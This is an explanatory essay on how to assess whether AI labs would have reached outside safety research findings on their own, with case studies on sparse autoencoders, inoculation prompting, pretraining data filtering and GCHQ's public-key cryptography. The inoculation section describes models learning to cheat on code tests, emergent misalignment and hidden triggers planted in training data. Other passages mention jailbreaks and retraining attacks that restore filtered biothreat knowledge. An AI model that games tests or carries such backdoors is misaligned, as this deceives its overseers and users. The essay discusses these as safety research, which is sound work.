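Removing all outside work requires a starting date. If we remove only what outsiders did after Toy Models came out, Anthropic still has its own theory, its list of strategies and everything published earlier. It loses the interim report, the replications, Sharkey's comments and anyone else who might have done the same work, such as the other researchers who Conjecture's team knew were working on the problem. The finding would probably still have come, but the delay could have been longer than if we removed only the interim report.

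If we remove outside work from every period, we lose the sparse coding of the 1990s, the word-embedding papers and Bricken's training. We might also lose Toy Models, which drew on much of the same mathematics. P is then very low for any deadline worth discussing, because labs depend on academic science in general. We learn little from this about whether outside AI safety research in 2022 and 2023 made a difference.

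### How to trace precursors in documents

Most of this history is public, but the two matching papers contain only part of it. An investigator can look for the rest in this order:

1. **Compare the citations, and read the sentences around them.** Cunningham and colleagues write that they are "building on" Sharkey's work, which says far more than a place in a list. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites Toy Models, the interim report and both 2023 papers in one parenthesis, where a reader can't tell a source from what came out of it. Bikard's search for papers that share credit could make the same mistake. The interim report and Anthropic's October paper have no author in common and appeared in successive calendar years, so they would pass his filters on authors and dates.

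2. **Do the same for each precursor.** The search has to go back until it reaches sources that would still exist without X. Stopping at the interim report would miss that its authors were responding to a lab paper, and stopping at Toy Models would miss sparse coding.

3. **Read the acknowledgements of all these documents.** They show who had access to work before it was public. The acknowledgements of the interim report are more useful here than those of the September paper, because they name Bricken ten months before his own paper came out.

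4. **Put forum posts, progress notes and comments in date order.** Those written before the pair appeared are the most valuable, since their authors weren't yet defending a claim to credit. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, from April 2023, records that its authors had had little time for the project since December, which helps explain why other people finished it. Later recollections need checking against the dates. One reader who reviewed the interim report had the chronology of the papers confused and corrected himself only after Sharkey pointed it out.

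5. **Look for shared vocabulary and design choices, and ask how arbitrary they are.** Two teams that both penalise the total activity of their features may simply have read the same textbook. A newly coined measure such as mean max cosine similarity is much better evidence of a link, and a shared mistake is better still. The interim report's authors divided their sparsity penalty by the number of features, which Sharkey later called "pretty silly". If the same division had turned up in Anthropic's code, it would have been hard to explain except by copying. Differences need comparing with the precursor as well as between the two papers.

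6. **Draw the arrows, and write beside each one the document that supports it.** The arrow from the interim report to Anthropic rests on the May notes and the June post. A missing arrow usually rests on nothing more than the lack of a citation, which is weak evidence because people forget where they met an idea and don't cite most conversations. The investigator can then delete whatever X removes and see which routes to the lab's result are left.

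## Tracing shared people, programmes and tools

Contact here means any route by which one team could learn of the other's work before publication. A document search finds only the contact that people wrote down, but AI safety researchers also hear about each other's unpublished work in weekly meetings, in shared offices and when a colleague changes jobs.

Some of these routes are much better documented than others. Joint authorship and thanks for comments appear in the papers, and job moves appear on people's websites, often with dates. Conversations between people who share an office for three months may leave no record. Mentoring deserves the most attention because it starts before there is any result to leak and continues every week until the result is found.

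### The fellowship programmes

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme's largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and strong fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 MATS scholars.

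Philanthropic donors fund MATS. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers each fellow $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. It also announces a move to three cohorts a year, which will increase the number of fellows.

A paper by a MATS scholar may have begun as a lab employee's idea. In the "megastream", a large group of MATS mentors, Anthropic runs a session at the start of the programme where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Scholars try out projects for about a week and then state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones.

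Scholars also hear the pitches for projects they don't choose. An OpenAI researcher's idea could therefore appear a year later in a paper by a scholar who declined to work on it, and the paper would have no source to cite for the idea.

Anthropic runs its own fellowship programme, which began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. They work for four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and the fellows choose a project and develop it with the mentors. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, and a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. Fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, so a fellowship doesn't in itself give access to the company's internal systems.

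Over 65% of these fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full time. One fellow also developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of its safeguards.

MATS is less specific about where its alumni go. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, but doesn't separate labs from other employers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) mentions two people doing pretraining work at Anthropic. A later alumni survey had 123 respondents, but according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, they chose to take part and were mostly the engaged and successful alumni. For any particular pair, an investigator will learn more by looking up each author than from these averages.

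### What a title page leaves out

In an ordinary lab project, the lab pays, and its employees think of the question and run the experiments. In a fellowship project, a lab employee may think of the question while a charity pays and someone with no permanent job runs the experiments. The paper's title page shows only an institution beside each name, so it doesn't show who did what or who paid.

The affiliations on a paper's title page can mislead. A paper that lists no lab may have started at a lab's pitch session, and one that lists a lab may be mostly the work of people the lab didn't employ. Affiliations also change, as when an outside author on the 2023 sparse-autoencoder paper had joined Anthropic by 2024.

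It's more useful to find out who proposed the project, paid for it, did the work and saw the results as they came in. If different institutions filled these roles, whether the paper counts as a lab's or an outsider's depends on what the counterfactual removes.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025 two teams released papers on the same day, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, about training a language model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw. The method is to ask for the flaw in the training prompts. For example, a model trained on code that works only for the one test it can see learns to cheat in this way. If the training prompts explicitly ask for code that passes only that test, the model cheats less once the request is removed. Both teams suggest that this works because the request already produces the cheating, so training changes the model's default behaviour less.

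In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The team also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave much more widely. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

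In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on smaller, open models with four kinds of flaw: cheating on code tests, relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong answers in maths, and writing toxic replies. The technique reduced all four and mostly preserved the skills the team wanted the models to learn. With two of the four coding instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example showed cheating. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, though small changes in wording could make a large difference.

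Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the unwanted behaviour after training with this technique. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same in GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code, even under a harmless system prompt.

The paper by Wichers and colleagues also reports the main finding credited to Tan and colleagues, so the two match, although only Tan's team tested the technique against hidden triggers planted in the training data.

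| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7 | 11 |
| Lab employees | None listed | 2, both at Anthropic |
| Other affiliations | Center on Long-Term Risk, University College London, McGill University, UK AI Security Institute | 2 Anthropic Fellows, 5 MATS scholars, 1 at Constellation, 1 at Redwood Research |
| Support | Grants from Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation | Anthropic Fellows Program |
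| Acknowledgements | 11 people, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic | Daniel Tan, for suggesting the name |
| Description of the other paper | Concurrent work on small open models, showing that they still learn useful skills | Concurrent work that doesn't measure the effect on learning new skills |

The shared name and release date are the most striking similarities, but neither is evidence about how the teams got their results. According to a footnote to the joint post *Inoculation prompting*, each group learned of the other late in the research. They decided it was too late to merge, but agreed to use the name from Tan's group and to release on the same date. The shared name only shows that the teams talked after doing most of the work, unlike the measure that Anthropic took from Conjecture's report.

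The footnote gives no date for "late". The groups had close ties. Marks advised Wichers and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues thank him for feedback and discussions. He and four of the others they thank had earlier written a paper together on subliminal learning, in which traits pass between models through unrelated data. Tan and colleagues then tested inoculation prompting on that effect.

Both teams also cite the earlier paper that introduced emergent misalignment. It reported that a model didn't become broadly misaligned if the prompts in its training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which is very close to inoculation prompting. Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke helped write that paper, so removing all their work might also remove part of what Wichers and colleagues built on.

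There is some evidence that the two groups took different paths from there. In a comment on the joint post, someone who had worked on the Wichers project recalled that its original theory was to make the instructions agree with whatever training rewarded, so that a model wouldn't learn to disobey. Tan and colleagues instead start from the problem of how to learn one trait from data that contains several. But the commenter was writing after both papers had appeared.

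### Is this a lab against an outsider?

Tan and colleagues are clearly outsiders. The other team mixes Anthropic employees with Anthropic Fellows and MATS scholars, and the fellows and scholars did most of the hands-on work. Nevan Wichers, a fellow, ran the experiments in the four main settings, and the other fellow, Aram Ebtekar, developed the theory. Three of the MATS scholars built a proof of concept. The two Anthropic employees, Marks and Fabien Roger, advised, and Marks helped revise the text. On Anthropic's research blog, Wichers and colleagues describe the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

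It seems fairest to call this a comparison between a lab-sponsored team and an outside team. If the groups learned of each other late, the pair is good evidence that Anthropic and its fellows would have reached the finding without Tan and colleagues' paper. But if we imagine removing all outside research, and count fellows and MATS scholars as outsiders, we also lose nine of the eleven authors on the Anthropic side. Marks and Roger might have done the work themselves or found colleagues to do it, but the matching findings don't show that they would have.

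Both papers describe a third project, led by Ariana Azarbal, as concurrent work. It applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Wichers co-wrote both that project's paper and the Wichers paper, so counting three separate discoveries would count those three people twice.

### Putting a number on contact

Suppose outsiders publish 1,000 findings, and a lab would have reached 300 of them in time on its own, so the prior for any one finding is 30%. Suppose also that a matching lab result appears for 80% of those 300, which gives 240 matches. The lab can match the other 700 only through contact.

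If contact alone produces a match 5% of the time, it adds 35 matches. Then 240 of the 275 matches, or 87%, are for findings the lab would have reached anyway. If contact alone produces a match 40% of the time, it adds 280 matches, and only 240 of 520, or 46%, are for such findings. As a formula, with c for the chance of a match through contact alone,

**P(lab would have got there, given a match) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × c).**

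This uses the likelihood-ratio rule again, but here contact determines the chance of a match if the lab needed the outside work. The answer drops below 50% once c passes about 34%.

People rarely have a direct estimate of c, but they can calculate it by multiplying the chance that the lab hears about the work in time by the chance that it then produces a match. If the first is 50% and the second 80%, c is 40%. If they are 10% and 50%, c is 5%. Finding a shared mentor greatly raises the first chance but is little evidence about the second, because the lab also needs time to act on what it heard. In the inoculation case, Wichers and colleagues would have had trouble designing and running all their experiments after learning of Tan's work late. For direct contact between those two teams, 5% therefore seems closer to the truth than 40%, assuming the footnote's account is accurate.

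Contact can also change the 80% figure. Two groups that discover each other may agree to publish together, as these did, when one might otherwise have given up on publishing. Contact then makes a match more likely, even though both groups would have reached the result without it.

### Which way the idea went

The calculation so far assumes that ideas leak from the outsider to the lab. If they leak from the lab to the outsider, the conclusion reverses, because the lab already had the idea.

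Suppose an investigator knows that the key result passed between a lab and an outsider, but not in which direction. If the outsider got it from the lab, the lab needed no help, and P(X, t) is 100%. If the lab got it from the outsider, suppose there is a 20% chance that the lab would have reached it in time anyway. An investigator who thinks it 70% likely that the lab was the source should put P(X, t) at 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 20%, or 76%. If they think it only 30% likely, the figure is 44%. So the investigator can't tell from evidence of contact alone whether to raise or lower their estimate.

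Fellows get ideas from the lab at the pitch session and share results with their mentor at every meeting. Many later bring their skills to the lab as employees.

A lab that supplied an idea might also not have produced the finding on its own. A mentor who pitches a project to fellows may have nobody on staff with time to do it, so without the fellows the question might have gone unanswered for years. An investigator who learns that the idea came from a lab should therefore ask whether the lab had started or planned any experiments before it handed the project over.

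### Distance

Contact is more likely between some teams than others. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx used simultaneous discoveries as a natural experiment to measure how much location matters. When two academic teams publish the same finding, firms should in principle be equally interested in both papers. Bikard and Marx counted how often company patents cited each paper, and compared teams inside and outside "hubs", places where firms do a lot of research in the same field.

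In 1998, for example, teams in Boston and Dallas published the same discovery about cell death in the same issue of *Cell*. The Boston paper received more citations from patents. Across 313 papers reporting 146 discoveries, company patents were about 10% less likely to cite a paper from outside a hub than one from inside a hub, even after accounting for the distance between the university and the firm. The gap didn't appear among academic inventors, and it was smaller for universities with formal links to industry or a stronger reputation.

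Who employs the scientists also affects whether patents cite their work. In *Made in academia*, Bikard (2018) studied 479 patents that could have cited either an academic paper or an industry paper reporting the same discovery. The patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper.

Both studies measure attention to publicly available work, mostly in the natural sciences, so their percentages don't transfer to AI safety. Even if they did, a 10% reduction would only lower c from 40% to 36% and raise the final estimate from 46% to 49%. But if location affects which published papers companies notice, it probably affects which drafts and conversations they learn about far more, because a researcher in another country can read a preprint the day it comes out but can't overhear what people in a Berkeley office are working on.

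When a lab and an outside team reach the same result, it is better evidence that the lab got there on its own if the team has no ties to Berkeley, London or the fellowship programmes. A remote team that talks to a former MATS mentor every week does have such ties.

### When both teams use the same AI model

Two teams can also depend on the same tool without being in contact. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography, submitted 3 hours and 18 minutes apart on the same day in July 2026. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of the University of California, submitted *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026) first. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, followed with *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (2026). Both papers credit the core ideas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

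The problem was to encrypt a message so that nobody can split the encrypted version into two parts that each reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier schemes were inefficient or needed extra assumptions to be secure. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before. He and Sahai then heard the question at the same talk in Berkeley, and each took it to the same model. Ragavan ran the model for two hours at a time, checking and redirecting it between runs. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had his proof about two weeks after the idea formed.

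Neither team was from a lab, but the case shows how a shared tool can produce matching results. The two groups worked separately and used the model in different ways. But their main proof ideas aren't independent, because the same model supplied the step that people would normally credit to the authors. They also worked on the same question. Just before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the model's first proposed construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier that year, so the new contribution was the proof that it was secure enough.

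The word "independent" soon became harder to interpret. By August, at least three teams had extended Ananth and Sahai's July proof. One team's paper, *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026), lists the other two under "concurrent and independent work". The three teams may well have worked independently of one another, but they all started from the same proof.

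A lab can use its own models before anyone else can. If one of those models can answer a research question, the lab could have the finding within days of asking, but it may have nobody who thinks to ask. If two teams get the same answer from the same model, that shows the answer is easy to reach once somebody has the question, not that a lab would have thought of the question.

An investigator can rerun a shared model without knowledge of the finding, which isn't possible with a human research team. They could give the same model the question and only the literature that existed before the outside work, then count how often it finds the result. The model's training data would have to predate the finding, and it couldn't be allowed to search the web. If it succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the step from question to finding was probably easy for anyone with access to the model.

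### Did contact supply the result or only speed it up?

People who think the lab would have got there anyway can reasonably reply that a lab may hear about outside work, move faster because of it, and still reach the result through its own efforts. Suppose a lab would have finished in December, but a conversation in June prompts it to put more people on the project and finish in September. P(X, t) is then low for a September deadline and high for a December one. If the conversation instead supplied a method the lab would have taken years to find, P(X, t) is low for both deadlines.

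Several kinds of evidence can help to tell these cases apart:

| Evidence | If contact only sped up the lab | If contact supplied the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lab records from before the contact | The hypothesis and perhaps some early results | A different question, or nothing relevant |
| What the lab heard | That someone else was close | How to get the result |
| What changed afterwards | Staffing, pace or release date | The hypothesis or the method |
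| Design choices in the lab's paper | Its own, with its own reasons | The outsider's, including arbitrary ones |
| Similar teams with no contact | They get there somewhat later | They rarely get there |

Earlier records are again the strongest of these. The last row is hard to use in AI safety because most teams working on the same problem have had some contact.

In the inoculation case, the participants report changing only the name and the release plan. The papers also differ in a way that suggests the two groups worked separately. Tan and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Wichers and colleagues evidently tried both placements, and chose the user's message because it did less damage to the model's abilities in preliminary experiments.

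A dated document from before the two groups knew about each other would be stronger evidence. Fellowship programmes are good places to look for one. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at the end, and a mentor who pitched a project may still have the slides. If a plan for the Wichers project described the technique before anyone on the project had heard of Tan's work, later contact could have affected the timing but not supplied the idea.

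## Allowing for lab work that was never published

Hidden lab work means results a lab had reached but not published when the outsider published. Labs choose which results to release, and documents and contacts can reveal only work that somebody disclosed. If a lab had a finding before the outsider and did not disclose it, it looks from outside just like a lab that never had it.

In two hypothetical histories of the same 100 findings, outsiders reach all 100 and publish them promptly. One history has a secretive lab, which publishes half of its results regardless of which side got there first, and the other has an open lab, which publishes everything.

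| | Secretive lab | Open lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lab reached the finding first | 50 | 25 |
| Lab reached it second | 50 | 25 |
| Lab never reached it | 0 | 50 |
| **What the public sees** | | |
| Lab published first | 25 | 25 |
| Outsider published first, lab later | 25 | 25 |
| Only the outsider published | 50 | 50 |

The public sees the same thing in both cases, although the secretive lab reached every finding and the open lab reached only half. Collecting more publications wouldn't help, because the same ambiguity could remain even with 10,000 findings. To tell the two labs apart, an investigator has to know how often each one publishes what it finds.

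### What people say about lab publication

Most of the evidence of unpublished lab work is testimony. Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped launch its coding product, Codex. He wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, bioweapons and self-harm, and that most of this work wasn't published.

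Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in an online discussion of that passage that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), and that there isn't much of it. He said the unpublished work is usually about practical risks. The two accounts are compatible, since French-Owen was mainly describing the practical work.

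Gao's main disagreement was with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that draws attention to existential risk. Gao had never met any, but he added that he was probably unusual, partly because he is much more willing than most people to ignore incentives, and that he had heard of colleagues being blocked. So some of this research was published and some wasn't, but two people's experiences aren't enough to work out a percentage.

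*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS fellowship, collects these statements and adds others from unnamed staff. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for work that describes a problem without a solution. Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other in 2025, described a more open company. The first said that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt the company commercially. Both said that some work stays unpublished, and the second said that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

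For Google DeepMind, the main source is an April 2025 report in the Financial Times by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris. It drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that DeepMind defended the changes and said it remained committed to advancing research. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, scientists also told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the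 GPT Models* that one current researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper introducing the transformer.

An embargo of that length can reverse the apparent order of two results. Suppose DeepMind finishes a paper in January and holds it until July, while an outsider publishes the same result in May. DeepMind seems to be two months behind, although it finished its paper four months before the outsider published. Outsiders usually can't tell which papers the embargo covered, so they can't correct for the delay.

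These accounts mostly describe 2023 to mid-2025, and policies can change quickly, so the accounts offer only a starting guess for a finding from 2026.

### Why labs stay silent, and what that hides

Labs often leave work unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a good paper takes a lot of effort, and a team under pressure may prefer to use its result in the next model. Small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Gao guessed that OpenAI values putting things into products more than writing about them.

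Labs also have good reasons to withhold safety work. Details of a successful jailbreak could help people misuse a released model, and some safety techniques also make models more capable. Text about AI systems misbehaving may enter training data and make later models more likely to misbehave.

Other reasons are commercial. A lab can sell its models more easily if it has a reputation as the only safe lab, and a method that competitors lack may give it a head start when regulation tightens. It may also prefer not to publish a safety method it considers too expensive to use, since people would then ask why it wasn't using it. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests these as possible incentives but says the benign explanations probably account for most unpublished safety work. The DeepMind report is better evidence of commercial motives, but it concerns the company's research in general.

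Which findings labs leave unpublished depends on why they don't publish them. If the main reason is the effort of publishing, labs will mostly leave out minor results, and they would probably have published a finding striking enough for an outsider to build a paper around. Labs worried about competitors would instead withhold some of their most useful methods, and labs worried about publicity would withhold problems that nobody has fixed. An investigator should therefore allow for more unpublished work on some subjects than on others. For OpenAI, the allowance should be larger for a practical safeguard than for research on existential risk, because French-Owen and Gao both say that the unpublished work is mostly practical.

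The size of the allowance depends on two guesses. Let h be the probability, before looking for a lab publication, that the lab already had the finding when the outsider published. Let q be the probability that the lab would have published it by now if it had. If the lab has published nothing,

**P(lab had it, given silence) = h(1 − q) / [h(1 − q) + (1 − h)].**

If h is 50% and a lab publishes 80% of such results, its silence lowers the probability that it found the result to 17%. If the lab publishes only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 44%, so its silence is very weak evidence.

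### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Developers can try to keep a language model from helping with biological weapons by removing the relevant text from its training data. Three documents about this appeared in August 2025, one from outside researchers and two from labs.

The outside paper was *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Their two-stage filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

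The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, then attacked them by training them further on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models protected by existing post-training methods. The team saw no damage to unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, and the tests measured fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous kind.

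OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had filtered the two open-weight models' data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters" from GPT-4o. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so its practice was at least 15 months older than the outside paper. OpenAI had also disclosed the practice in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which listed CBRN among the kinds of material that the company filtered out.

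The third document, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), came out on 19 August. It describes using a classifier to find harmful CBRN information and training models from scratch without that information. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their beneficial abilities. Chen's team can hardly have built the classifier, trained the models and tested them in the few days after the outside paper appeared. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 among several documents in which developers mention filtering.

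So two labs were using or experimenting with filtering before the outside paper came out. But a lab can use a method without testing it, or test it without sharing the result. O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it, or how they judged whether it worked.

OpenAI may have compared filtered and unfiltered models privately. The *GPT-4o System Card* offers slight evidence that OpenAI hadn't found what the outsiders found. It describes filtering as an additional layer of defence and says that most effective mitigations come after pre-training. If OpenAI had known that filtering was ten times harder to undo, it would probably have given filtering more prominence. GPT-4o's weights were private, so OpenAI had less reason to study what happens when strangers retrain a model.

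Anthropic tested filtering, but the main result from Chen and colleagues is about what the model knows after pre-training, not whether an attacker can restore the missing knowledge.

P(X, t) therefore depends on which finding people credit to the outsiders. If the finding is the idea of filtering out CBRN material, P is 1 even if X is everything the outside team did on this project, because OpenAI was already doing that. If it is the discovery that filtered models withstand thousands of steps of retraining, no public document shows that either lab had it in August 2025. Anthropic already had filtered models and would only have needed to attack them, which is a reason to put P fairly high for a deadline a year later. But Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so its staff may not have thought the experiment worth running.

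The outside paper clearly changed what other people could learn. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the labs had the resources to do such work, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. EleutherAI's announcement of the paper, *Deep Ignorance*, cites the gpt-oss card as an example of a developer reporting filtering without describing its method.

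Before August 2025, someone building an open-weight model could read that OpenAI filtered its data, but not how it did so or how well the filtering worked. Afterwards they could download the outside researchers' code and models, although the team held back its filtered data as a precaution. The paper, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Public work on filtering has continued, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) is a cost-effective way to shape what models can do, even when the labels used to choose the tokens are imperfect.

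### Public-key cryptography

Outsiders may never see enough of a lab's files to settle a case like this. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, did release several internal papers on public-key cryptography, but more than twenty years after its staff wrote them.

With older ciphers, two people have to share a secret key before they can exchange messages. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in an internal report in January 1970 that this was possible, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, supplied one in November 1973 that relied on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different method in January 1974, and in August 1976 he described a simpler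 way for two people to agree on a key.

Outsiders knew nothing of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in November 1976, along with the same way of agreeing on a key that Williamson had just described. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a method very close to Cocks's, and published it in full in 1978. GCHQ stayed silent until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The papers it then released included a history he had written in 1987.

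If X is all the outside work, then P(X, t) for GCHQ finding a practical public-key method is 1 for any deadline t after November 1973, so the outside work made no difference to whether GCHQ found one.

The outside researchers made an enormous difference to everyone except GCHQ. They published public-key cryptography in 1976, 21 years before GCHQ disclosed its own work, and without them the agency might have kept the secret much longer. By 1997, ordinary web browsers used it because of their discovery, so GCHQ had little left to protect.

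The answer is different if we remove only Diffie and Hellman. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, started working on the same problem in 1974 without knowing about them. The public would probably have got the idea from him or someone else within a few years.

When the lab is the only other source, the two kinds of knowledge are related like this:

**P(public has it by t) = P(lab has it by t) × P(lab has published it by t, given that it has it).**

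If a lab was 95% likely to have a finding by the deadline, and 20% likely to have published it if it did, then without the outsiders the public would have had a 19% chance of having the finding. For GCHQ in 1990, the first two figures would have been close to 100% and 0%.

For this purpose, the public includes rival labs. Google DeepMind gains nothing from a safeguard that OpenAI has kept to itself, unless the idea leaks. Leaks are more likely among AI labs than at GCHQ, whose staff had a legal duty to keep its secrets. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". An investigator who hears that "the labs already knew" should still ask which lab, because one lab may have known something that another didn't.

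An organization that doesn't publish a finding may also do little with it. The journalist Steven Levy reports that Ellis told Diffie when they met that the outsiders had done a lot more with the idea than GCHQ had.

### When a lab says it already had the result

GCHQ's claim is convincing because it released dated papers, by named people, that contain the mathematics. But the papers support some parts of the claim better than others. They show that Cocks had his method years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The evidence is less clear for the key agreement method that Diffie and Hellman published. Williamson's paper on it is dated August 1976, and Diffie and Hellman had sent theirs to a journal in June. The belief that Williamson already had the method in 1974 rests mainly on what people at GCHQ remembered. The GCHQ papers also don't discuss digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman proposed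 as another use of public-key methods.

An investigator should therefore check whether a lab's evidence covers the whole finding. Ellis's 1970 report, for example, would strongly support a claim to the idea but not a claim to a working method.

Dated internal documents are usually the best evidence, provided they contain the result itself. A proposal shows only that someone had the question. The lab controls its own files, so it helps if a third party can inspect the originals and their editing history. A lab could also publish a cryptographic hash of each internal report on the day it is finished. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Publishing it doesn't reveal the report's contents, and if the lab later releases the report, anyone can check that it hasn't changed since the hash was published.

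**System cards** are public and dated, so a lab can't easily backdate them, though an investigator should look for an archived copy in case the lab has revised the text. They are also brief, so one sentence about CBRN filters establishes that OpenAI used them, but not whether anyone had measured their effect.

Outsiders can test **product behaviour** on a model released before the outside work. Open-weight models are best for this because a company can update a model on its own servers but can't change copies that people have already downloaded. If such a model does unusually badly on questions about dangerous biology, its developer may have filtered the training data, or may have used too little biology text for an unrelated reason. The model's behaviour also can't show whether the developer knew how well the safeguard would hold up.

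Named witnesses are more useful than anonymous ones because others can check what job they had and when. French-Owen, for example, had worked mainly on products, and he called his account a "little window" into a big company. Evaluators should ask witnesses what they personally saw and whether they saw it before the outside paper appeared, because people often say "we all knew that" about a result that seems obvious afterwards.

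A lab's claim that it already had a result is weak evidence without documentation. Suppose an investigator thinks it 30% likely that the lab had the result. If the lab would claim to have had it 60% of the time when it did and 30% of the time when it didn't, the claim raises the probability to only 46%. If the lab instead produces a dated report of the result, which it would do 60% of the time when it had the result and 2% of the time when it didn't, the probability rises to 93%.

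Labs also choose when to disclose unpublished work. A company has good reason to release an old report showing that it found something before an outsider did, and little reason to announce that it searched its records and found nothing. Anyone who collects only the claims that labs volunteer will overestimate how often labs were first. It would be fairer to choose a list of outside findings in advance and ask the lab for its records on all of them, much as people have been able to do with some private stocks of software flaws.

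### When the outsider prompted the lab's project

People can also allow too much for unpublished work. When a lab's paper comes out some months after an outsider's, the lab's defenders often argue that large projects take a long time, so the lab must have started first. Sometimes it did, but in other cases somebody at the lab started on the problem after reading the outsider's paper.

The time between the two papers can sometimes show whether the lab had already started when the outsider's paper appeared. If no team could have done the project in less than four months, and the lab's paper appears six weeks after the outsider's, the lab had already started. If it appears nine months after, the lab could have started before or after the outsider's paper came out. The shortest plausible time is falling in some fields, as Ragavan's two-week proof in quantum cryptography shows. Experiments that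 require training large models from scratch still take longer.

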